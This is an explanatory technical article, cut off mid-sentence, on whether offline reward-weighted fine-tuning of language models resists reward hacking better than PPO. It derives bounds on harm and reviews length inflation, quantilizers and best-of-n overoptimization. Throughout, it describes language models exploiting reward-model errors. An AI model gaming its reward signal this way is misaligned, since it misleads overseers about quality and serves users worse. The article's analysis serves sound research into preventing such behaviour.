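# Whether offline reward-weighted training limits exploitation of learned reward models

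## What is reward-weighted training, and why is it said to be safer than online reinforcement learning?

Reward-weighted training is a way to fine-tune an already trained language model for a particular use, starting from responses that already exist. A second model, the reward model, scores each response, and training then raises the probability of the responses, more so for those with higher scores. In the main alternative, online reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses throughout training and the reward model scores them. The reward model's errors affect both methods. In 2023 several groups proposed reward-weighted methods for language models and suggested, among other advantages, that these methods exploit such errors less. The usual reason given is that training cannot reward a response that is not in the data.

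### The reward model and its errors

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they like better. So developers collect prompts $x$ with two responses each, have people (or another model) choose between them, and fit a scoring function $r(x,y)$ to the choices. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices in one line:

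$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, $r$ is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. This matters once the scores are used as weights.

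The score is a rough proxy for quality. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) fitted a reward model to more than 110,000 comparisons, and it picked the response people preferred in about 75 percent of held-out pairs. Some of the misses presumably come from noise in the human labels and others from errors in the model, but the score alone doesn't show which.

Lambert writes that if training pushes hard enough on such a score, true quality first rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call this exploitation, overoptimization or reward hacking. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples, because the language model learns to earn higher scores on new prompts too. Quality can still fall because the score measures it imperfectly.

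The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists exploiting writing style, particularly length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Longer answers tend to win in preference data because they are often more thorough. A reward model trained on that data learns to score long answers highly, even when a short one would be better.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in online training comes from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known online algorithm, on WebGPT, a collection of long-form questions with human-rated answers. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the average reward rose by 0.82. They then grouped the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. Among answers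 of similar length, reward had risen by only 0.02, or 2 percent of the total gain. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the two sets of answers barely overlapped in length. In a second run, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15 percent. On technical questions from StackExchange, about half of the gain was unrelated to length.

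Longer answers are not always worse. To test what the learned reward model added, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that scored answers only on length, with a target of 156 tokens. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for training with the learned reward model. Answers averaged 118 tokens after training with the formula and were nearly twice as long after training with the learned reward model. The judges may also have favored long answers.

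The problem has continued in models released since 2023. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes reward models that gave longer outputs higher scores regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Checks made before training often failed to stop the model from drifting toward longer outputs once reinforcement learning began, so the developers monitored for this drift during training and recalibrated the reward model when they detected it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a persistent flaw of reinforcement learning.

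### The weighted loss

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes the responses in a dataset more probable, all of them equally. Reward-weighted training multiplies each response's term in the loss by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. If all the weights are equal, the loss is equivalent to that of supervised fine-tuning. A response with weight zero has no effect on training. Since no weight is negative, the loss never directly lowers a response's probability, and a poorly scored response becomes less likely only because others become more likely.

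Methods differ mainly in how they turn a score into a weight:

- **A filter.** The weight is 1 if the score clears a threshold, or if the response is the best of several to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. Lambert treats this under the name of rejection sampling and counts it among the most widely used methods in preference fine-tuning. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.
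- **The reward itself.** The weight is $r(x,y)$, which works only if the scores are never negative.
- **The advantage.** The weight is $A = r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ estimates the score that the starting model would earn on that prompt. Responses with a negative advantage get weight zero. This keeps easy prompts, on which every response scores well, from dominating.
- **An exponential** of the reward or the advantage, such as $e^{A/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ concentrates nearly all the weight on the best responses. *OGPO* (2026), a method for training models that control robots, uses an exponential advantage weight with a cap, so that a handful of examples cannot dominate the update.

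The choice of weighting matters because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. If the weights are raw rewards, adding 10 to every reward leaves the reward model's predictions of human choices unchanged but makes the weights nearly equal, so training becomes close to plain supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting a baseline removes the added constant. The constant doesn't affect a best-of-several filter, and with exponential weights it becomes a common factor that changes only the step size.

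Why should weighted likelihood count as reinforcement learning at all? Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, give a short derivation. Let $\pi_0$ be the model that wrote the data. The expected reward of the trained model equals the average over the data of $r \cdot \pi_\theta/\pi_0$. For any positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Put the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_0$ in place of $u$, and for non-negative rewards it follows that

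$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[\,r(x,y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,] + \text{constant}$$

Training on reward-weighted likelihood raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward only while the trained model still equals $\pi_0$, and Mukherjee and colleagues expect a wide gap in practice. The bound applies to the proxy reward and has no term for true quality.

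### When each method consults the reward model

PPO runs as a loop:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. **The reward model scores them.** Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, normally the starting model.
3. Another network, the value function, predicts the score to be expected at each token. The difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage.
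4. Training takes a few gradient steps, typically one to four. They raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one.
5. The updated model replaces the old one, and the loop returns to step 1.

Step 4 maximizes, with $\rho$ as the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

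Once an update has moved a token's probability far enough in the desired direction, clipping removes the gradient that would move it further on the same batch. This limits only the individual step, so the policy can still move far over many steps.

Reward-weighted training in its basic form is a straight line:

1. Developers assemble a set of prompts and responses.
2. **The reward model scores each response once.**
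3. A fixed rule turns the scores into weights.
4. Training minimizes the weighted loss on this set until it stops.

In PPO, the reward model keeps scoring text from a language model that its earlier scores have shaped. If it overrates an odd kind of response and the language model produces one, each later batch will contain more of them. In offline reward-weighted training, a mistaken score can give too much weight to a response already in the dataset, but it cannot add more extreme examples to the data.

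### A-LoL, RAFT and ReST

Three algorithms from 2023 carry most of the argument, and they differ more than the common label suggests.

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, or A-LoL, which trains only on existing responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset produces a reference model, and a small network on top of the frozen reference model learns to predict the score that model earns on a given prompt. A training response's advantage is its actual score minus this prediction. The algorithm discards every response with a negative advantage. In the main experiment, on conversations with a helpful and harmless assistant, that removed about a third of the responses, even though people had preferred all of them to an alternative. The algorithm weights the remaining responses by advantage twice, by sampling them in proportion to it and by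 multiplying the loss by it.

A-LoL adds one more factor, the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This is PPO's ratio taken over the whole response, and it is clipped in the same way to keep it near 1. A variant sets the ratio to exactly 1, which leaves only weighted likelihood.

RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own highest-ranked responses. In each round, Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts and had the current model write $K$ responses to each, with $K$ between 8 and 32. The reward model ranked the responses, and the model trained for two passes on the best response to each prompt. The newly trained model then generated the responses for the next round. At $K = 32$, the reward model scored 65,536 responses per round, and the reward leveled off after 10 to 12 rounds. In effect, the model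 learns to produce in one attempt what was previously its best of $K$, which raises the target for the next round.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, built two nested loops and tested them on machine translation. In the outer loop, called Grow, the current model generates many translations of each source sentence. These are added to the original human translations, and the reward model scores them all. In the inner loop, called Improve, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold, then repeats this with higher thresholds. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the thresholds rose through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each Improve step starts from the model produced by the previous one and uses a lower learning rate, because the filtered dataset shrinks and language models overfit small datasets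 quickly. The model generates new translations only after the last Improve step. RAFT is the special case with one Improve step per Grow step.

In their published pseudocode, A-LoL and ReST use the reward model during training as well as to score the data beforehand. Both decide when to stop training by checking the reward on validation examples, and A-LoL measures it on fresh responses from the model being trained. These scores never enter the gradient, but they influence which version of the model is kept, which is a weak form of selection on new text.

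### What "offline" covers

People call all of these methods offline, and the word hides a difference that decides how much of the safety argument applies.

| Regime | Who wrote the responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | People or other models, before training | A-LoL |
| Single batch | The starting model, once | ReFit; ReST with one Grow step |
| Resampling rounds | The latest model, again and again | RAFT; ReST with several Grow steps |

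Neither the model being trained nor the reward model influenced the text in a fixed dataset. The assistant conversations that Baheti and colleagues used contain responses from a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters. In another experiment, they trained on Reddit replies that users had downvoted.

When a single batch of responses comes from the starting model and each is weighted by its reward, the first gradient step is the same as in a basic online reinforcement learning method. Gulcehre and colleagues point out a similar resemblance for ReST's filter. After that step, the online method discards its responses and draws new ones, while reward-weighted training keeps using the same batch. Single-batch training is still in use. Mukherjee and colleagues, at Adobe Research, trained question-answering models to ask clarifying questions with a method called ReFit, which simulates conversations,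 scores each one, and fine-tunes once with the score as the weight. They chose it for practical reasons, since exact policy-gradient training would need new conversations after every update. They also offer a variant with standardized scores, which gives below-average conversations negative weights. That variant is not strictly reward-weighted likelihood, because it lowers the probability of some responses.

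Resampling rounds restore the feedback loop, because the reward model again scores text from a model that its earlier scores have shaped, though in large, infrequent batches. Dong and colleagues describe RAFT's data as generated online by the model being trained. They wanted this because a fixed dataset can teach a model to compete with the best possible policy only if it contains the kinds of responses that policy would give, and for open-ended text it rarely does. RAFT still differs from PPO in how much it trains on each batch and in having no negative weights. If each round lasted only a few gradient steps, the lack of negative weights would be little short of the only difference.

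Offline methods also include contrastive preference methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train on pairs of responses and raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Unlike reward-weighted training, these methods use no separate reward model and push down the probability of some responses, so findings about them only partly apply to reward-weighted training.

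### The claim as its authors made it

Gulcehre and colleagues make the claim most directly, writing in their introduction that online methods are prone to reward hacking, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset and therefore need less computation and are "less prone to reward hacking." Their own method, ReST, adds to its dataset during training, which the paper lists as an advantage because the model is then not limited by the quality of the original data. The paper makes a more modest safety claim for ReST, which is that developers can inspect the data between the separate generation and training stages and perhaps catch reward hacking there. It also warns that each additional Grow step, which generates new data, increases the risk of overfitting to the reward model.

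Dong and colleagues also argue that developers using RAFT can mitigate reward hacking "by monitoring the selected samples," because the filtered dataset shows plainly what the model is about to learn. This works only to the extent that someone looks at the samples and recognizes the problem, and it would apply equally to an online method whose developers stopped to read each batch.

Baheti and colleagues make the boldest claim. After their PPO runs settled into very short answers, they concluded that PPO needs a good starting model and "a well calibrated reward model," and that offline methods don't have this limitation. Taken literally, that is too strong, because A-LoL also gets its advantages from a reward model. If that model scores long answers too highly, the long answers in the dataset will carry too much weight.

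## Why would a fixed dataset limit the damage from reward-model errors?

Weighted likelihood has an exact optimum, and the formula for it makes the intuition about absent responses precise. More usefully, the formula also gives an upper bound on how much harm reweighting can add. This bound depends on how unequal the weights are.

### The optimum of weighted likelihood

Take one prompt $x$, and let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. With enough data, minimizing the weighted loss amounts to maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\,w(x,y)\log\pi(y \mid x)\,]$. Now define

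$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}$$

This is a proper probability distribution as long as no weight is negative and at least some are positive. Rewriting the objective in terms of it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\,w\log\pi\,] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]\,\big(H(\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big)$$

The entropy $H(\pi^*)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A model that can represent any distribution therefore does best by matching $\pi^*$ exactly. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio et al., 2021) proves the same result for tasks with many successive decisions, with expected future reward as the weight. For A-LoL, the formula describes only the variant that fixes the probability ratio at 1.

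Training multiplies each response's original probability by its weight relative to the average weight. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and weights of 1, 2 and 0. The products are 0.5, 0.6 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives about 45, 55 and 0 percent. A fourth response that isn't in the data starts at zero and stays there whatever its weight. Training never uses the reward model's score for that response, even if that score would be far too high.

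Excluding responses that the data-generating model could never produce gives less protection on its own than it seems to, because a language model gives every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, so nothing is excluded. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same restriction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives its optimum as $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, up to normalization, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Exponentially weighted likelihood has exactly this optimum when the reference model generated the data.

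A finite dataset excludes some responses, but it may still contain one that the reward model overrates. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that exact reweighting, repeated over many rounds, never leaves the initial support and converges on the highest-scoring response within it. If that response scores highest because of a reward-model error, staying within the support doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the error. Any real protection has to come from limiting how far training can raise a response's probability.

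### A ceiling on harm

At the optimum, the density ratio $\pi^*/\mu$ equals $w/\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]$. Suppose that no weight is more than $C$ times the average. Let $h(x,y) \ge 0$ be any measure of harm, for instance 1 if a response contains an invented citation and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{w}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}\,h\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[h]$$

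If 1 percent of the responses in the data are harmful and $C$ is 10, at most 10 percent of the trained model's responses will be harmful. The inequality holds for every kind of harm at once, and for any reward model, because scores affect the result only through the weights. Applying it therefore doesn't require knowing in advance what the harm is or which responses the reward model misjudges.

| Weighting | Largest density ratio $C$ | Example |
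|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps the top fraction $q$ | $1/q$ | Top 10 percent: 10 |
| Best-of-$n$ | At most $n$ | 32 responses per prompt: 32 |
| The reward itself | Highest reward divided by average reward | Highest 1, average 0.5: 2 |
| Exponential, $e^{r/\beta}$ | At most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards | $R=5$, $\beta=1$: 148; $R=5$, $\beta=0.5$: about 22,000 |

For the filter, the weights are 1 and 0 and their average is $q$, so the ratio is $1/q$. Under best-of-$n$, a response with probability $p$ can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Its density ratio is therefore at most $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$, which never exceeds $n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this expression to bound the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the original model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For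 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that depend more on the largest density ratio as their order parameter increases. At very high orders, that bound approaches $\log n$, which corresponds to a ratio of $n$.

The exponential row is the worrying one because halving the temperature $\beta$ squares the ceiling on the density ratio. The ratio comes close to that ceiling when high scores are rare, as they would be if they came from occasional large errors. A finite sample of $N$ responses also limits the ratio to $N$, reached when all the weight is on one response, but this limit gives little protection when $N$ is large.

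A small example shows the differences. Of 1,000 responses to a prompt, 10 are bad, and the reward model scores those 10 highest. A filter that keeps the top 10 percent keeps 100 responses, including all 10 bad ones. Their share rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, exactly the ceiling. The filter has thrown away 900 good responses and not a single bad one. Other weightings of the same data do better or worse:

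- If the bad responses score 10 and all the others 5, weighting by the reward itself raises the bad share only to about 2 percent.
- Best-of-32 picks a bad response whenever at least one appears among the 32 draws, which happens 27.5 percent of the time.
- Exponential weights with $\beta = 1$, on the same scores of 10 and 5, raise the bad share to 60 percent.

Online reinforcement learning has no comparable built-in limit. If the model samples the bad responses and they earn the most reward, it can learn to produce only those. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, partly because it works on individual tokens. Even if clipping kept every token's probability ratio below 1.2, a common setting, the ratio for a whole 100-token response could reach $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million.

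### Why a KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so an enormous increase in the probability of one rare response adds little to the divergence. Suppose the reward model overrates a response that has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. Raising that probability to 10 percent and scaling all the others down proportionally makes the response 100,000 times more likely, but produces a KL divergence of only about 1.06.

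Best-of-7, by comparison, has a KL divergence of about 1.09, using the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The two models have moved almost equally far by this measure, yet best-of-7 cannot make any response more than 7 times as likely as it was originally. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods apply.

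The $\chi^2$ divergence averages the density ratio itself:

$$1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to a reward model's errors and proposes penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence instead. The $\chi^2$ divergence is about 10,000 for the one-in-a-million response and below 3 for best-of-7.

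Reward-weighted training limits $\chi^2$ divergence without an explicit penalty. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies models that imitate their own successful attempts. Such training turns out to solve a constrained problem exactly: it achieves the largest first-order improvement available within a certain $\chi^2$ distance of the original model, and the data themselves fix that distance. If a whole response counts as one choice and its weight is its reward, the link takes one line:

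$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]} - 1 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]^2} = \chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\mu)$$

If a model trained this way raises the average proxy reward by 20 percent, its $\chi^2$ divergence from the data distribution is exactly 0.2. A larger divergence always comes with a matching percentage gain in proxy reward, but this does not guarantee a gain in true reward.

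This caution also limits the benefit. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 percent of the time and another 50.5 percent, and the original model picks them equally often. Weighting by success raises the success rate from 50 percent to 50.005 percent, one hundredth of the possible gain. Developers who find this too slow can count only returns above a high threshold as successes. Russo shows that this can produce a larger improvement, at the risk of pursuing something other than the true objective.

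### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) analyzed the same trade-off for software agents in the 2016 paper *Quantilizers*. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of some base distribution, such as the actions a person might plausibly take. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015). For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times.

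Sampling from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, ranked by utility, gives the highest expected utility of any strategy that keeps expected cost within $1/q$ times the base distribution's. This limit must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls on a single action, so no action can be more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. Under that cap, the best strategy raises the probability of the highest-ranked action to its limit, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which selects the top fraction $q$. In reward-weighted training, a filter that keeps this top fraction therefore gives the highest expected proxy reward of any weighting with the same ceiling on harm.

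Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns quantilization into a training method that ranks demonstrations of a task by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ and trains a model to imitate them. This is reward-weighted training in which each demonstration is either kept or dropped. Carey splits true performance into the proxy reward and a hidden part that the proxy misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ in the demonstrations, then the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus $k/q$. This bound is about the strongest form of the case for offline training. It doesn't hold for a strategy that gives any probability to an action absent from the demonstrations, because they contain no evidence about the hidden part of that action's performance.

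The guarantee holds only if the hidden part has one sign. Suppose half of the responses in a dataset have a hidden value of +100, half have −100, and the reward model scores the second half slightly higher. A filter that keeps the top-scoring half keeps only the −100 responses. Average harm doubles from 50 to 100, which the bound allows for $q = 0.5$, but the average hidden value falls from zero to −100 because the benefits that offset the harm are gone. MIRI's summary lists this case, in which ordinary actions have very high or very low value, among those where quantilizers behave poorly. Carey proves that if the hidden part can take any value, only imitating the whole dataset keeps a guarantee.

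A weaker bound does cover errors in both directions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, rely on an inequality that limits the reward model's average error on the trained model's responses by its error on the original ones. In its simplest form, with $\hat r$ for the proxy reward and $r^*$ for the true reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

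If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1, its average error is at most 0.32 after a top-10-percent filter and at most 0.11 after the gentler reweighting that raised proxy reward by 20 percent. True reward can fall only if the gap between proxy and true reward grows by more than proxy reward does, so a small error in the data and mild weights limit how far true reward can fall.

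Carey also tested the method on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed proxy rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned proxy reward for leaning forward. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning agents earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and the filtered imitators earned more true reward than these agents. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, keeping the top 1 percent helped substantially on the hopping task, but filtering did somewhat worse on the other two. Much of the protection in these tests therefore seems to have come from imitation itself.

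### How many times training consults the reward model

With $N$ fixed responses, training consults the reward model $N$ times, and the largest error among those $N$ scores is the most it can exploit. Suppose that each error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \epsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_i \epsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\epsilon_i}\big] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

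Taking logarithms and setting $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \epsilon_i\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For 1,000 responses, this is about $3.7\sigma$. A weighted average of the errors cannot exceed the largest error, so the limit holds for any choice of weights.

The limit grows very slowly with the number of responses. A million responses raise it only to about $5.3\sigma$, and the 65,536 responses that RAFT scored in one round correspond to about $4.7\sigma$. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose queries, rather than in how many they make. Online training uses earlier scores to choose new queries.

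In a toy model, each response is a vector of 1,000 features with length 1. All responses are equally good, and the reward model's error is a weighted sum of the features, with independent random coefficients of standard deviation $\sigma$. The error on a randomly chosen response also has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the largest error among 1,000 random responses will be at most about $3.7\sigma$ on average. But 1,000 well-chosen queries to the reward model are enough to work out every coefficient, and a response that lines up with those coefficients has an error of about $\sqrt{1000}\,\sigma$, or $32\sigma$. PPO doesn't solve for the coefficients, but its gradient steps move the policy toward responses that line up with them. Features can't combine this freely in real text, so the figure of 32 is only an illustration.

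Gao and colleagues similarly contrast best-of-$n$, which searches close to the initial model, with reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the previous one, in their language-model experiments. Rafailov and colleagues add that responses generated during this process may fall outside the reward model's training distribution.

Gao and colleagues show that if true reward and error are independent and both Gaussian, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy reward. If their variances are also equal, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to half a point of expected true reward. Selecting the responses with the highest proxy reward then raises true reward by less than the proxy indicates, but it never makes the average response worse. This may not hold for errors with heavier tails.

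### The premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The weights are bounded, so that no response counts for many times more than the average.
2. Harmful responses that the reward model overrates are rare in the data. A factor of 10 is tolerable when 1 percent of responses are bad, but at 20 percent it gives a ceiling above 100 percent, which is no ceiling at all. Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute overoptimization to models drifting away from the human-labeled data on which the reward model was accurate, which is a reason to expect fewer errors near those data. A preference for length, though, affects ordinary responses too.
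3. The trained model reproduces the weighted distribution. A neural network only approximates it and gives some probability to responses that it has never seen.
4. No new data enter. If developers sample the trained model and reweight its responses, the density ratios multiply, and a later phase of online training removes the ceiling altogether.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, stronger penalties for departing from the reference model during offline training led to more damage from reward hacking during later online training. The offline stage used conservative preference training, so the finding applies only partly to reward-weighted training. Still, it suggests that a cautious offline stage does not protect against reward hacking once online training begins.

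Developers control the first premise directly, and they have a reason to relax it, because sharper weights bring larger gains in proxy reward. In the example with 1,000 responses, 2 percent of the kept responses are bad if developers keep the top half. With the same dataset and scores, that share rises to 10 percent if they keep the top 10 percent, 50 percent if they keep the top 2 percent, and 100 percent if they keep the top 1 percent. ReST's Improve steps tighten the filter in this way on a single batch of translations, with thresholds as high as 0.99. The ceiling $C$ is the reciprocal of the fraction of translations that pass, so it is 20 if 5 percent clear the last threshold and 100 if 1 percent do.

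## Can the reward model be exploited by selection alone?

Selection alone can exploit a reward model. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives the clearest evidence because it involves no training. An unchanged model writes $n$ responses, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer, so no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before. If true reward still falls as $n$ grows, the reward model must score some responses that the unchanged model already writes too highly. Whether true reward falls depends mostly on the reward model's errors among the highest-scoring responses.

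### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human labels would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The language model had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

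The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is about 1.4 for $n = 10$, 3.6 for $n = 100$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest value they tried. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the starting model closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to 60,000, so its fit at larger $n$ was a prediction. The coefficient $\alpha$ gives the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ gives the strength of the effect that eventually reverses the improvement.

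The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, reaching that point takes far more samples than reaching the peak. If gold reward peaks at $n = 100$, then under this formula it returns to its starting level at about 5 million samples.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparison data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to overoptimization. The larger model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

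One test question was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it was a sentence about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for single questions are this erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The pothole answer also shows a weakness of the design, because the gold reward comes from a fallible model and any mistake it shares with the proxy model is counted as quality.

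### Best-of-n against PPO

Gao and colleagues also trained the same language model with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The gold reward followed a different formula, with its own coefficients:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

When gold reward is plotted against KL divergence, PPO appears to both improve and degrade it more slowly than best-of-$n$. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods this way, so the slower decline does not show that PPO is safer. Under PPO, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward.

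At equal proxy reward, which both methods optimize, the two curves are similar, however. PPO begins with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, and later reaches a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-$n$ does. In this experiment, then, a given increase in proxy reward was not clearly safer when it came from selection. Selection offers protection in practice because it raises the proxy reward slowly, and few developers will generate 60,000 samples per prompt.

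Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward achieved at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### From best-of-n to reward weights

Results about best-of-$n$ carry over to reward-weighted training more directly than one might expect. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by proxy reward, with $u = 0$ for the lowest and $u = 1$ for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at rank $u$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the fact that the expected true reward of best-of-$n$ is

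$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the selected response's rank. At $n = 64$, the selected response comes from the top 1 percent about half the time.

The optimum of weighted likelihood has the same form. If $w(u)$ is the weight at rank $u$, the expected true reward is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,w(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 w(u)\,du}$$

A filter that keeps the top 10 percent averages $Q$ over the top tenth of the ranks. If $Q$ rises all the way to the top, a stricter filter or a larger $n$ can only help. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-$n$ can get worse with more samples only if $Q$ falls somewhere. If $Q$ falls only within the top 1 percent, a top-10-percent filter will hardly be affected, but a top-0.1-percent filter will keep only responses from the region where $Q$ falls. Testing the reward model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs, as is usual, could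 fail to reveal the problem because few pairs include those responses.

### Selecting on noise

The mildest kind of error is random noise that has nothing to do with quality. Let $X$ be the true reward and $Z$ the error, independent and Gaussian with mean zero, so that the proxy reward is $X + Z$. Gao and colleagues use the standard result

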